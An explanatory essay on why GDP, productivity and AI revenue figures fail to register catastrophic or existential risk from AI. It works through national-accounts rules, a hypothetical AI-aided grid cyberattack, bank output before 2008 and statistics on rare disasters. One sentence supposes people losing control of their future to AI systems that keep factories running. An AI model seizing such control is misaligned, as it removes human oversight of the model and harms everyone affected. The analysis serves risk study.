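# How Economic Measures of AI Progress Miss Catastrophic Risk

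## What GDP, productivity and revenue measure, and what a tail risk is

Governments, investors and technology companies often judge progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by how much it adds to gross domestic product (GDP), how much more each worker produces with it, and how much revenue the companies selling it take in. These figures measure what people produced or sold over some period, not the chance of a future disaster. Some economists and AI researchers therefore argue that a country's figures can be excellent while its risk of catastrophe steadily grows.

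### The economic measures

A bakery with five employees sells $400,000 of bread to households in a year and spends $150,000 on flour, electricity and other supplies. A firm's value added is the value of what it produces minus the cost of what it buys from other firms to produce it, so the bakery's is $250,000.

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. A good is final when it has reached its last user, so statisticians count the bread, at $400,000, but not the flour, whose value is already in the price of the bread. If all the suppliers are in the same country as the bakery, statisticians can also add the $250,000 of value added at the bakery to the combined $150,000 added at the mill, the farm, the power station and the other suppliers, and get the same total. British ministers often quote gross value added (GVA), the national sum of value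 added, which differs from GDP only by taxes and subsidies on products.

The bakery's ovens lose $20,000 of value a year to wear, and subtracting that leaves a net figure of $230,000. Net domestic product makes the same correction for a whole country, and the international accounting standards of 2025 also subtract the depletion of natural resources such as oil. The American economist Simon Kuznets had already calculated a net figure in *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934). He added up the market value of the year's commodities and services, then subtracted the part of the nation's stock of goods, both raw materials and equipment, that was used up in making them.

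Productivity is output per unit of input. If the bakery's staff work 10,000 hours a year in total, they produce $25 of value added per hour. Economists also use a broader version, total factor productivity, which rises when an economy gets more output from the same labour and capital. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) calls it a key driver of long-run growth.

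Annualized revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If the bakery takes $50,000 in December, its annualized revenue is $600,000, which is 50% more than it actually sold that year. The figure is misleading here because Christmas sales are unusually high, but for a fast-growing company it may describe present size better than last year's sales do. Revenue also includes the cost of inputs such as flour, so it is larger than value added and should not be compared directly with GDP.

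Every figure so far is a flow, which is measured over a period. A stock is measured at a moment, such as the value of the ovens, the building and the cash in the till on 31 December. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, an owner who neglects the ovens can have a good year while the business loses value.

### Kinds of risk

Suppose the owner now cancels a $5,000 yearly inspection of the gas pipes. The bakery buys less from others, so its value added rises to $255,000 and its output per hour also rises. The inspector loses the same $5,000 of sales, so GDP does not change. But the yearly chance of an explosion that flattens the street rises, say from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

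That yearly chance is a hazard rate, the probability per year that a given disaster happens if it has not happened yet. The explosion is a tail risk, the chance of an outcome far worse than the usual range, named after the thin far end of a probability curve. If the explosion would cost $50 million, a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 means an average loss of $50,000 a year, about a fifth of what the bakery adds to the economy, even though the actual loss in most years is zero.

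Small annual risks add up over time. In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year, or 1 in 550, which is lower than Leigh's figure of about 1 in 300 for the annual chance of a house fire. Doubling the annual risk would raise the risk over the century from 17% to about 31%.

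Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, whether or not recovery is possible. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Leigh at one point applies Ord's figure to extinction alone, but it covers all existential risk, including a collapse that people survive but never recover from.

The two ideas differ in whether recovery is possible. Kuznets found that US national income fell 53% during the Great Depression, from $83.0 billion in 1929 to $39.4 billion in 1932. Part of that drop came from falling prices, and he thought the real contraction might be 30 to 40%. The economy later regained what it had lost. After extinction, Leigh writes, there is "no rebound, no catch-up growth".

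"Tail risk" is a slightly awkward name for the AI case, because it suggests something very improbable. Leigh cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. These are opinions, and there is no long record of past cases to check them against. But if the odds are near that level, the term fits the severity of the outcome better than its probability.

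### What national income was for

The first official American figures on national income began with Senator Robert La Follette's 1932 request for a report, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The country had planned its First World War economy with poor data and was now in a depression. La Follette wanted more federal spending and needed to know where it should go. Kuznets, who ran the study, set out to measure how far economic activity had contracted and which industries and incomes had suffered most.

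Kuznets described the limits of his estimates in his Senate report, which Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* quotes. He left out unpaid work within families and illegal trades such as bootlegging. He warned that a single definite number can give an impression of "a precision and simplicity" that the thing measured may lack. He also complained that people treated the estimates as measures of welfare, because a country with twice the income of another is not twice "as well off" unless a great many other conditions hold.

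In the United Nations' *Secretary-General’s High-Level Expert Group sets out a set of indicators* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres describes GDP as a "narrow metric of economic output" that came to carry more weight in policy than its architects intended. The UN's expert group would keep GDP and add other indicators alongside it.

GDP was not designed to measure safety, so saying that it fails to do so is a weak criticism. The criticism matters only where people treat output as the test of whether AI is going well, which they do to varying degrees.

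### Output as a yardstick for AI

The best-known example among people who forecast AI is Ajeya Cotra's definition of "transformative" AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined it as software that "makes growth go 10x faster". She explained her reasoning in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Economic growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and roughly 1% after it, a tenfold change. It is now 2 to 3%, so another tenfold change would bring it to 20 to 30% a year. The world economy would then double every three or four years, instead of every 23 to 35 years at present rates.

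The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the standard definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, but objects that people could lose the ability to prevent a disaster before growth speeds up. Cotra, though, was using growth to measure the size of AI's impact, not as a sign that things were going well. Open Philanthropy took an interest in transformative AI because it wanted to reduce the risk from it.

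Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed economic growth as the benchmark for AI in *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to declare that they themselves have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. "The real benchmark," he said, "is: the world growing at 10%." Patel calculated that this would add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Nadella added that he watches Microsoft's revenue from running AI models as a check on how much computing capacity to build. He was contrasting growth with hype, and he and Patel discussed AGI safety separately later in the interview. His benchmark is a sensible test of whether AI is useful outside the industry, but it doesn't measure whether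 the growth was achieved safely or recklessly.

British ministers have presented AI as a growth policy. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament that AI was "a defining economic opportunity for the coming decade" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She said the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had estimated that AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion to UK gross value added (GVA) in 2030. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament the same range in October 2026, but as the government's own assessment, and called it "hugely uncertain". *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) traces the government's earlier figure of £400 billion to a study that Google had commissioned.

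In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the finance minister, John Healey, promises to spread the benefits of "AI-enabled growth" across the country. The same package sets aside £165 million for defence against biological threats and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. Ministers can give Parliament at least a rough estimate of what AI will add to output. For the security measures they can give only a budget, which shows the cost of reducing a risk but gives little indication of how much risk remains.

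The American document leaves out more. The Council of Economic Advisers collected studies of how much AI might raise GDP, whose estimates range from about 1% to more than 45%. It generally excluded the implications of AGI, "both economic and otherwise", from its analysis, while noting that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all aim to build AGI or something beyond it. That choice is defensible in a paper about measurable trends, but it means that the systems behind most of the worry about extinction play almost no part in the estimates.

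### Three different complaints

In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh said that a society that doubles its GDP and also doubles its extinction risk has made "a much less impressive bargain than the national ...". The accounts would show only the doubled output. Doubling the risk is close to harmless if it starts at one in a billion, but serious if it starts at Ord's 1 in 550. Leigh himself weights future wellbeing by the chance that humanity survives to enjoy it.

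People who say that GDP "ignores" the dangers of AI may mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

One claim is that the figures miss harm already done. The bakery's chimney dirties the neighbours' washing, but this doesn't reduce the bakery's value added. With AI, the equivalent might be the savings someone loses to a fraudster using a cloned voice. Because such harm has already happened, investigators can in principle find the victims, value the damage and subtract it from the figures.

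Another claim is that the figures miss a build-up of risk, as with the uninspected gas pipe. No harm has happened yet, so the claim can be true even in a year when AI did nothing but good. Supporting it requires an estimate of the probability of harm, which records of sales or damage don't directly provide.

The remaining complaint is that the figures miss permanent losses. The national accounts eventually showed the damage from the Great Depression because there were still statisticians and an economy to measure, but neither would exist after human extinction. A permanent loss short of extinction could be even harder to see, because measured output might keep rising if people lost control of their future to AI systems that kept the factories running.

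Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others. Subtracting the cost of dirty washing still leaves out the danger from the gas pipe. Charging the bakery each year for the average damage from an explosion would count that danger, but it would treat the destruction of the whole street as a large repair bill, which makes sense only if somebody is left to do the repairs. The UN's statement that an economy can grow while safety deteriorates could mean that more people are being harmed now or that the risk of future harm is rising. Leigh's phrase for what GDP ignores, "the hazard of permanent collapse", combines the build-up of risk with the permanence of the loss. An economist could reasonably believe that AI has done little measurable damage so far but that the hazard is rising, or could accept that the hazard is rising but doubt that any likely disaster would be permanent.

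## How national accounts record damage, repair and risk-taking

When a disaster destroys factories and power lines, a country's statisticians record the loss on the national balance sheet, not in GDP or net domestic product. Those two figures reflect the production that the disaster interrupted but not the assets it destroyed. A large cyberattack is a useful test of these accounting rules because it involves several kinds of damage and repair.

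### A cyberattack in the accounts

Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion. Its buildings, machines and software lose $150 billion of value a year to wear, so its net domestic product is $850 billion. Attackers then use AI to find flaws in the software that controls its power grid. They burn out transformers, ruin industrial pumps and erase programs that had no backup, destroying $40 billion of assets. Shops and clinics close and trains stop running for several days, which costs the country $12 billion of value added.

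The closures lower GDP to $988 billion and net domestic product to $838 billion, because the lost services were never produced. The $40 billion of destroyed assets lowers neither figure.

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international rulebook for these figures. The United Nations' *Other changes in assets and liabilities accounts*, a draft chapter of the 2025 edition, puts catastrophic losses under "other changes in the volume of assets", an account for changes in wealth that did not come from production, purchases or price movements. The chapter defines catastrophic losses as the result of "large scale, discrete and recognizable events" that may destroy a great many assets. Its examples include earthquakes, wars and technological accidents such as a release of radioactive particles.

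Cyberattacks are not on the list. *Other changes in the volume of assets and liabilities* reproduces the European rules of 1995, which come closest by mentioning "severe acts of crime" alongside natural disasters and war. If statisticians decided that the attack was worse than normal damage but too small to be a catastrophe, they would enter the loss under another heading of the same account, and GDP and net domestic product would be the same as if they had classed it as a catastrophe.

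Other kinds of damage also stay out of both figures. If the attackers steal money, GDP does not change, because the standards do not treat taking something without the owner's agreement as a transaction. If the attack frightens investors and share prices fall, statisticians record the fall in a separate revaluation account. If patients die because a hospital loses power, the loss does not appear on any balance sheet, because the main accounts do not include a value for human capital, as the United Nations' *National accounts and measures of wellbeing and sustainability* acknowledges. The deaths affect GDP only through the work those people would have done.

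It makes sense to leave destroyed assets out of GDP, because GDP measures what a country produced this year and already counted a destroyed transformer in the year it was built. The case for leaving them out is weaker for net domestic product, which is supposed to subtract the assets that a country uses up. For this measure, statisticians distinguish normal from abnormal damage. Under the 1995 European rules in *Consumption of fixed capital (K.1)*, depreciation includes a provision for accidental damage "which can be insured against", so the delivery vans that companies lose in ordinary crashes do lower net domestic product.

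If AI made small cyberattacks routine, statisticians would have to raise their allowance for normal damage, and net domestic product would fall. According to the United Nations' draft, keeping the old allowance would require continual corrections and make the figures for net output in later years too high. Similarly, losses from stocks of unsold goods count against output if they happen regularly, even when they are very large.

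Two countries can have the same average loss but record it differently. If one loses $1 billion of equipment to cyberattacks every year for forty years, its statisticians subtract $40 billion from net domestic product over that time. If the other loses $40 billion of equipment in one day and nothing in the remaining years, its statisticians subtract nothing. Net domestic product includes a charge for risk, but not for tail risk, which consists of rare, very large losses.

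### Repair and defence

Clean-up spending after a disaster adds to GDP only in some cases, depending on who pays and what they buy. The common claim that disasters raise GDP because somebody earns money cleaning up is therefore only partly true.

After the attack, companies pay other firms an extra $5 billion for security monitoring and ordinary repairs. Statisticians treat this spending as intermediate consumption, like the bakery's flour. The firms they hire, together with those firms' suppliers, add $5 billion more value, while the companies themselves add $5 billion less, so GDP does not change. If the companies raise their prices to cover the cost, GDP in current dollars will rise, but the increase should disappear once statisticians adjust for inflation.

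The companies also buy $25 billion of new transformers, pumps and servers. Statisticians count these as investment, which is part of GDP, because they will last for years. The United Nations' draft introduction to the 2025 standards also counts major improvements that extend a machine's life as investment, but not ordinary repairs. It says the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Some analysts would count all repairs as investment, which would make the popular complaint closer to the truth.

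The government spends $3 billion on a new cyber-defence agency, and households spend $2 billion on identity monitoring and laptop repairs. These are final consumption, so they count towards GDP. (If people fix their own laptops, only the parts count.)

| What happens | Amount ($ billion) | Effect on GDP and net domestic product ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Services lost during the closures | 12 | −12 |
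| Equipment and software destroyed | 40 | 0 |
| Security services and ordinary repairs bought by firms | 5 | 0 |
| Replacement equipment | 25 | 0 to +25 |
| Government cyber defence | 3 | 0 to +3 |
| Household security and repairs | 2 | 0 to +2 |
| Total | | −12 to +18 |

The effects of the last three kinds of spending are ranges because they depend on the state of the economy. If every worker and factory was already busy, the country can build transformers only by making less of something else. If it imports the transformers, statisticians subtract the imports. GDP rises by the full amount only if people at home make the replacements with labour and machines that would otherwise have been idle. (The table ignores small changes in depreciation.)

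GDP is therefore between $988 billion and $1,018 billion. At the top of that range, it grows by a healthy 1.8% in the year of the attack, even though the country has $15 billion less equipment than it would have had otherwise and its people have gone without $12 billion of services. The extra growth comes from putting idle people to work, which a government could also do without an attack.

The same rules apply to prevention. A company that pays an outside firm to test its systems adds nothing to GDP, for the same reason that the bakery's gas inspection added nothing. A government that does similar testing adds the amount it spends. Under the new standards, according to slides by Singh (2025), statisticians are to count a central bank's work on financial stability as a service to the whole of society, valued at the sum of its costs. A central bank that halves the chance of a banking crisis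 therefore contributes no more to GDP than one that achieves nothing with the same budget.

### What the 2025 standards change

The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition. Its most relevant change is the new charge for depletion. Suppose our country sells $30 billion of oil in a year and, by extracting it, gives up $10 billion of future income. Under the 2008 rules, Singh notes, statisticians record that $10 billion under "other changes in the volume of assets", where they also record earthquake losses. Under the 2025 rules, they treat it as a cost of production, like wear on the drilling equipment. GDP stays at $1,000 billion, but net domestic product falls from $850 billion to $840 billion.

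The new edition also gives more weight to net figures in general. The United Nations' draft introduction calls net domestic product "conceptually superior" to GDP because it accounts for more of the costs of production. Countries have neglected it mainly because depreciation is hard to estimate. The draft encourages them to publish it alongside GDP.

The treatment of catastrophic losses has not changed. The draft chapter shows the editors' corrections to the 2008 text, and in the paragraph that defines these losses they changed little more than the name of one type of asset. The European rules of 1995 already had almost the same list of disasters, including tidal waves and radioactive particles, in *Catastrophic losses (K.7)*. So a government that switched its attention from GDP to net domestic product would get a better figure for worn-out machines and used-up oil, but it would learn nothing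 new about catastrophes.

The net figure can leave out even predictable damage. If the oil company's waste ruins farmland and rivers, the United Nations' draft records that degradation in the "other changes" account, whether or not anyone could have anticipated it. The draft subtracts oil depletion from the company's output, but not this degradation.

Charging for depleted safety would take a much larger change to the SNA than the one the UN made for depleted oil. In both cases people get more income now by giving up something they will want later, but an asset in the SNA must have an owner who benefits from it, and nobody owns a low chance of disaster. The atmosphere is not on any country's balance sheet for the same reason. Some economists would count safety as part of a nation's wealth anyway.

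Moving catastrophic losses into net domestic product would not solve the problem either, because they would sharply lower the figure, but only in the year of the disaster. In the years before, while the power grid was becoming easier to attack, net domestic product would be the same as under current rules.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

GDP also misses some benefits to people, including some that AI provides. Suppose a family pays an accountant $300 to prepare its tax return. The next year it uses a free AI chatbot, which does the job equally well. If the family saves the $300, GDP falls by $300. If it spends the money on restaurant meals, GDP stays the same, although the family now has both a tax return and the meals. Either way, statisticians give the chatbot's help no separate value, because it has no price.

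The family is in much the same position as people who cook their own dinner or look after their own children. Kuznets left such unpaid work out of his estimates, and GDP still omits it, which the United Nations' draft calls "a significant limitation" in using GDP to measure wellbeing. The omission is deliberate, because if statisticians counted housework as production, everyone who did any would count as self-employed, and unemployment would be almost impossible by definition. The draft encourages countries to publish separate accounts of unpaid work.

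GDP also leaves out disasters that somebody prevents. If a free AI tool had found the flaws in the power grid first, the country would have kept its $40 billion of equipment, and statisticians would have had nothing to record. Because GDP leaves out both the dangers and the benefits, it might understate or overstate what AI does for people, and a correction for the dangers alone would still miss the benefits.

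These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Economists can ask people how much money they would want to give up a free chatbot, and people can answer from experience. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe, so valuing the missing risk requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is as well as putting a price on the harm.

### How statisticians measured banks before 2008

Banking offers a precedent, because statisticians there had to decide how to count income that came from taking risks.

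Banks charge no explicit fee for most of what they do for customers, such as keeping money safe, processing payments and checking whether borrowers are likely to repay. They cover the cost by charging more interest on loans than they pay on deposits. To value these services, statisticians choose a reference rate, meant to be the pure cost of borrowing money, and count the difference between it and the rates on loans and deposits as payment for services. This method is called financial intermediation services indirectly measured, or FISIM.

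Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave an example with Brennan and Madouros in *The Contribution of the Financial Sector* (2010), using a reference rate of 4%. A £1,000 loan at 9% counts as £50 of services to the borrower. A £1,000 deposit that pays 3% counts as £10 of services to the saver, who accepts £10 less interest in return for a bank account. The total of £60 equals the £90 of interest the bank receives minus the £30 it pays.

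But lenders also charge more interest when they think a borrower might not repay. Haldane and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £100 to a company for a year at 7%, when the risk-free rate is 5%. Under the standard method, the bank's output is £2. The company has an A rating, which means a low risk of default, but bond investors would still want 1% more than the risk-free rate to lend to such a company. So £1 of the £2 is compensation for risk, and only the other £1 pays for the bank's services.

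Now suppose the bank has misjudged the company, which really deserves a BB rating. Investors who knew this would want 2% extra. The whole £2 is then compensation for risk. The bank's true output is zero, even though its staff assessed the borrower, because the company could have borrowed at the same rate in the market.

| How the bank's output is measured | Calculation on the £100 loan | Output |
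|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 7% − 5% | £2 |
| Adjusted for risk, using the bank's A rating | 7% − (5% + 1%) | £1 |
| Adjusted for risk, using the true BB rating | 7% − (5% + 2%) | £0 |

Banks carry risks that their customers would rather avoid, so there is a case for counting compensation for risk as output. Haldane and colleagues reply that anyone who buys a company's bond carries the same kind of risk, and statisticians do not count the bondholder as producing anything. The economist J. Christina Wang makes the same point on the economics site VoxEU with an imaginary bank, "the bank that did nothing", which holds risky loans, funds them mostly with short-term debt, and provides no services. It would earn a large income in normal times, and the official method would count that income as output. Wang notes that this bank closely resembles the structured investment vehicles that held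 subprime mortgages before the crisis.

The treatment of bad loans makes the problem worse. When a borrower goes bankrupt and the bank writes off the debt, statisticians record the loss under "other changes in the volume of assets", where they also record catastrophic losses. The bank's output includes the extra interest it charged for the risk of default, with no deduction for the default itself.

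In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, share prices of the major global banks fell by about half and world GDP shrank at an annual rate of about 6%. Yet Haldane and colleagues report that the value added of British finance, before adjusting for inflation, grew at its fastest pace on record. Finance reached 9% of the country's output, and its operating surplus (roughly, its profits) rose by £5 billion to £20 billion, also a record increase. This happened partly because banks feared more defaults and raised their interest rates to cover them, and the FISIM method counted the higher margins as higher output.

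Several economists have estimated how much bank output would shrink without the compensation for risk. Haldane and colleagues cite simulations by Mink (2008) in which adjusting for risk cuts euro-area FISIM for 2003 to 2007 to about 60% of its official level. Banks also charge fees, so their total output would fall by a smaller percentage. For the United States, Wang and two co-authors found that the official method overstated commercial banks' output by at least 21% between 1997 and 2007. Their correction also lowered the estimated return on banks' buildings and equipment from 17.8% a year to 6.8%, closer to the 9.3% for the private economy as a whole.

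These corrections use market prices to estimate how much of a bank's income is compensation for risk. For several years before 2008, the market price of risk was too low, so even the adjusted figures would have been too high. Haldane and colleagues compare a bank that misprices risk to a second-hand car dealer who keeps selling bad cars. Customers soon discover the bad cars, but a bank can misjudge risk for a long time before anybody notices.

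### How much difference it made to GDP

Despite errors like these in such a large industry, estimates of pre-crisis GDP growth were probably not badly wrong. Burgess (2011) reached this conclusion in *Measuring financial sector output and its contribution to UK GDP*, an article in the Bank of England's quarterly bulletin.

Official figures showed British finance growing by about 6% a year in the decade before the crisis, against 3% for the whole economy. Its output almost doubled while its workforce barely changed in size. Burgess thought some of this growth was an illusion, though higher margins for risk were not the main cause. Growth is normally quoted in "real" terms, after adjusting for inflation, and British statisticians calculated banks' real output by holding interest margins fixed at their level in a base year. The record of late 2008 was in current prices, but finance also grew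 by 5% in real terms that year, while GDP fell slightly.

The amount of lending drove the real figure. Statisticians adjusted the stock of loans and deposits for general inflation and counted any remaining growth as more services. Between 2002 and 2007 the number of mortgages that banks approved was fairly stable, which suggests that their staff were doing about the same amount of work. But house prices were rising fast, so mortgages got bigger, and the stock of mortgage debt rose by almost 60% after inflation. Some banks were also checking borrowers less carefully, a decline in quality that Burgess thought statisticians could not have recorded at the time.

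The effect on GDP was small because much of the dubious output went to other businesses. If statisticians overstate what a bank provides to a manufacturer, they also overstate the manufacturer's costs, and the two errors cancel in the national total. The same is true of mortgages, because the accounts treat homeowners as businesses that produce housing for themselves. Only overstating services to foreigners, or to households for purposes other than buying a home, would raise GDP directly.

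Burgess then tried different assumptions. If the real value of FISIM had not grown at all from 1997 to 2007, GDP growth would have been 0.15 percentage points a year lower. He thought this assumption was too harsh, since banks were processing more payments. If FISIM had grown at half the official rate, GDP growth would have been about 0.1 points a year lower, which he offered as "a very rough upper bound". Some errors understated growth. For example, the official surveys left out hedge funds, which were growing very quickly in London. The level of GDP was also not far off, with Wang and her co-authors estimating that American GDP was overstated by 0.3%.

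An error of 0.1 percentage points a year adds up to about 1% of a year's GDP after a decade. Haldane and colleagues put the cost of the crisis, including output lost in later years, at between one and five times annual world GDP. So mismeasuring bank output can't have hidden much of the danger. With the error corrected, the British economy would have shown growth of about 2.8% a year instead of 2.9%, which nobody would have read as a warning. People might have seen a warning in figures on the banks' debts and the quality of their loans, which GDP doesn't include.

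Banking is therefore a good precedent for the claim that GDP can be nearly right while the economy is heading for a disaster, but it supports the claim that hidden risk inflates GDP less well than it first appears to.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The bank's £2 included a payment for risk, but AI revenue does not, because customers do not pay extra for the risk that a model might help somebody attack a power grid. If a model becomes more dangerous and nothing else about it changes, its developer's revenue stays the same. Rising danger from AI therefore does not push up measured output through the accounting method alone, as rising danger in banking did in late 2008.

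Risk and revenue can still rise together for ordinary commercial reasons. Suppose an AI company cancels $5 million of safety testing by an outside firm. As with the bakery's gas inspection, the company's value added rises and GDP does not change. But if cancelling the tests also lets the company release a model three months early and sell households another $10 million of subscriptions, GDP may rise too. In either case, statisticians would not subtract anything for the added risk.

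Revenue reflects some dangers. Customers will leave a company whose model leaks their data or gives them bad legal advice, so the company has a commercial reason to prevent harm to them. It has less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't customers, because it doesn't depend on them for revenue.

Banks also impose risks on strangers, and the corrections to FISIM do not cover these. The adjustment from £2 to £1 removes the bank's compensation for bearing the risk that this borrower will default. It ignores the chance that the bank will fail and bring down others, at the expense of taxpayers and people who lose their jobs. Shareholders bear the first losses, but limited liability means that they can lose no more than they invested. A bank could price every loan correctly, earn its £1 of true output on each, and still make a crisis more likely. AI companies are most like banks in the risks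 they impose on strangers, and economists had not worked out how to subtract this part of banking risk.

Statisticians would also find it harder to correct for AI risk. For the loan to the A-rated company, they could look up what bond investors were charging for similar risks, and the 1% in Haldane's example represents a price that people paid. That price was too low before 2008, but it was based on a long record of companies failing to repay their debts. Nobody trades anything comparable for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and there is no record of past ones from which to estimate the right price.

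## Why years without a disaster say little about its probability

People have used AI widely for several years without a catastrophe, but this is only very weak evidence that the risk is small. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in ten years (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). A decade without a disaster is therefore likely whether the annual chance is 1% or 0.1%.

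Statisticians usually rule out an annual probability of disaster if it would produce a disaster-free record that long less than 5% of the time. By that standard, ten years without a disaster alone rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%.

| Yearly hazard rate | Chance of ten quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule the rate out |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5% | 10 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | about 300 |
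| 0.18% | 98% | about 1,660 |

The bottom row uses the yearly rate implied by Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk.

We also learn much less about the hazard rate from a year without a disaster than from a year with one. Suppose someone thinks the annual rate is either 0.1% or 1% and considers the two equally likely. After ten years without a disaster, they should put the probability of the lower rate at 52%. If a disaster happened in the first year instead, they should put the probability of the higher rate at 91%, though nobody would be left to make that update if the disaster were human extinction.

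These calculations assume that the hazard rate stays constant, which is doubtful for AI because companies keep releasing more capable models. If the rate starts at 0.01% and doubles every year, there is also a 90% chance of ten years without a disaster, but the rate reaches 10% in the eleventh year.

### Two growth paths

Suppose country A's output grows by 2% a year with no risk of disaster. Country B's output grows by 3% a year, but each year B has a 2% chance of a disaster that permanently halves its output. B looks better in every year without a disaster. It has about an 82% chance of avoiding one for a decade, and if the two countries started with equal output, B's would then be 10% higher. A finance minister who compared their growth figures would usually recommend copying B.

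Economists often compare risky paths by their expected log growth, under which a halving of output cancels a doubling. For A this is about 2% a year. For B it is about 1.6%, which is 2.96% from ordinary growth minus 1.39% for the risk of a disaster that halves output (2% of the natural logarithm of 2).

The difference becomes clear over a century, in which B has two disasters on average. A's output grows to 7.2 times its starting level. B's grows to 19 times if there is no disaster, which has only a 13% chance, and to 4.8 times if there are two, which is the median result. B finishes ahead of A in about 40% of centuries.

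Using logarithms affects the comparison. Averaged over lucky and unlucky centuries, B's output grows by 1.97% a year, almost as fast as A's, so someone who cared only about the average would be nearly indifferent between the two countries. Someone who dislikes large losses would choose A.

The choice between A's and B's paths also depends on the yearly chance of disaster, which B's statisticians may not know. B's path has higher expected log growth than A's if that chance is below 1.4%, and lower if it is above. B would need about 210 years without a disaster to rule out a chance above 1.4%.

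### Borrowing other countries' disasters

One country's record is short, but economists can pool it with the records of others. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, pooled records to explain why shares have paid so much more than government debt, a gap that makes sense if investors fear rare collapses. He looked for falls of 15% or more in output per person in 35 countries over 100 years. He found 60, or 1.7% per country per year, after excluding the periods just after wars, when governments cut their spending sharply. The average fall was 29%, and the largest, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, were 64%.

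Five of the 35 countries had no such fall: Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia and India. An economist with only the Swiss figures would have seen no decline worse than 11%. But Switzerland may have been no safer than its neighbours. At a hazard rate of 1.7% a year, a country has an 18% chance of going a century without such a fall, so about six of 35 countries would avoid one by luck alone.

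This is only a rough check, because the disasters were not independent. The two world wars and the Great Depression account for 47 of the 60. Barro notes that one could instead count three global shocks in a century, which gives a rate of 3% a year based on only three events.

The method works less well for AI. Barro could combine the records of many countries because they had all been exposed to wars and depressions for a century, but no country has had advanced AI for nearly that long. And if a catastrophe would strike the whole world at once, the records of all countries count as only one.

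### Growth-at-Risk

Some economists who study financial crises forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single figure. Growth-at-Risk is the growth rate that the economy has only a small chance, usually 5%, of falling below. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019) found in *Vulnerable Growth* that when US financial conditions get worse, the bottom of the range of forecast growth drops while the top hardly moves. An average forecast would hide much of that change.

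Forecasters estimate the 5% figure from past data using quantile regression, a method explained by the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2018). Economists plot past growth against the financial conditions that preceded it, then draw a line that leaves 95% of the observations above it. They read today's Growth-at-Risk off that line for current financial conditions.

Growth-at-Risk largely misses disasters that are less likely than 5%. Suppose country B's growth in quiet years varies around 3% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Its Growth-at-Risk is then about −0.3%. Adding the 2% chance of losing half of output lowers it only to −0.7%, and it would be −0.7% whether the disaster destroyed a tenth of output or nine-tenths. This omission could be large in practice. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, estimates that outcomes with a probability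 of 5% or less account for around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change.

The expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, solves this problem. Adding the disaster lowers country B's expected shortfall from about −1% to about −21%. But a forecaster can calculate that only after deciding that a disaster is possible and how likely it is. If the forecaster uses data from a few quiet decades, the disaster will not be in the data, and the expected shortfall will be −1% and the other measure −0.3%.

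Even familiar crises such as recessions are hard to predict from financial data. Reichlin, Ricco and Hasenzagl, in *Financial Variables as Predictors of Real Growth Vulnerability*, found that the extra interest risky borrowers pay gives little advance warning of very low growth, while debt outside the financial sector gave an earlier signal. They needed data from past recessions to learn this.

### The dismal theorem

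Barro's model treats the yearly probability of disaster as known. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when people have to estimate the risk from limited experience. His main example was climate change, but he meant the argument to apply to any danger that could do almost unlimited damage. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the result the "dismal theorem". In outline:

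1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. On a common assumption, its value rises fourfold when consumption halves, and a hundredfold when consumption falls to a tenth. It keeps rising without limit as consumption approaches zero.
2. If future growth follows a bell curve of known width, this causes no difficulty. The probability of terrible outcomes shrinks faster than the value of a dollar rises, so the average value over all outcomes is finite.
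3. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true curve may be wider than it looks. Allowing for this produces a curve with "fat tails", in which the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks much more slowly.
4. The value of a dollar now rises faster than the probability shrinks, and its average over all outcomes is infinite. Taken literally, this means that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the danger.

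No amount of data removes the infinity, because the theorem depends on the far end of the curve and ordinary years provide information about the middle.

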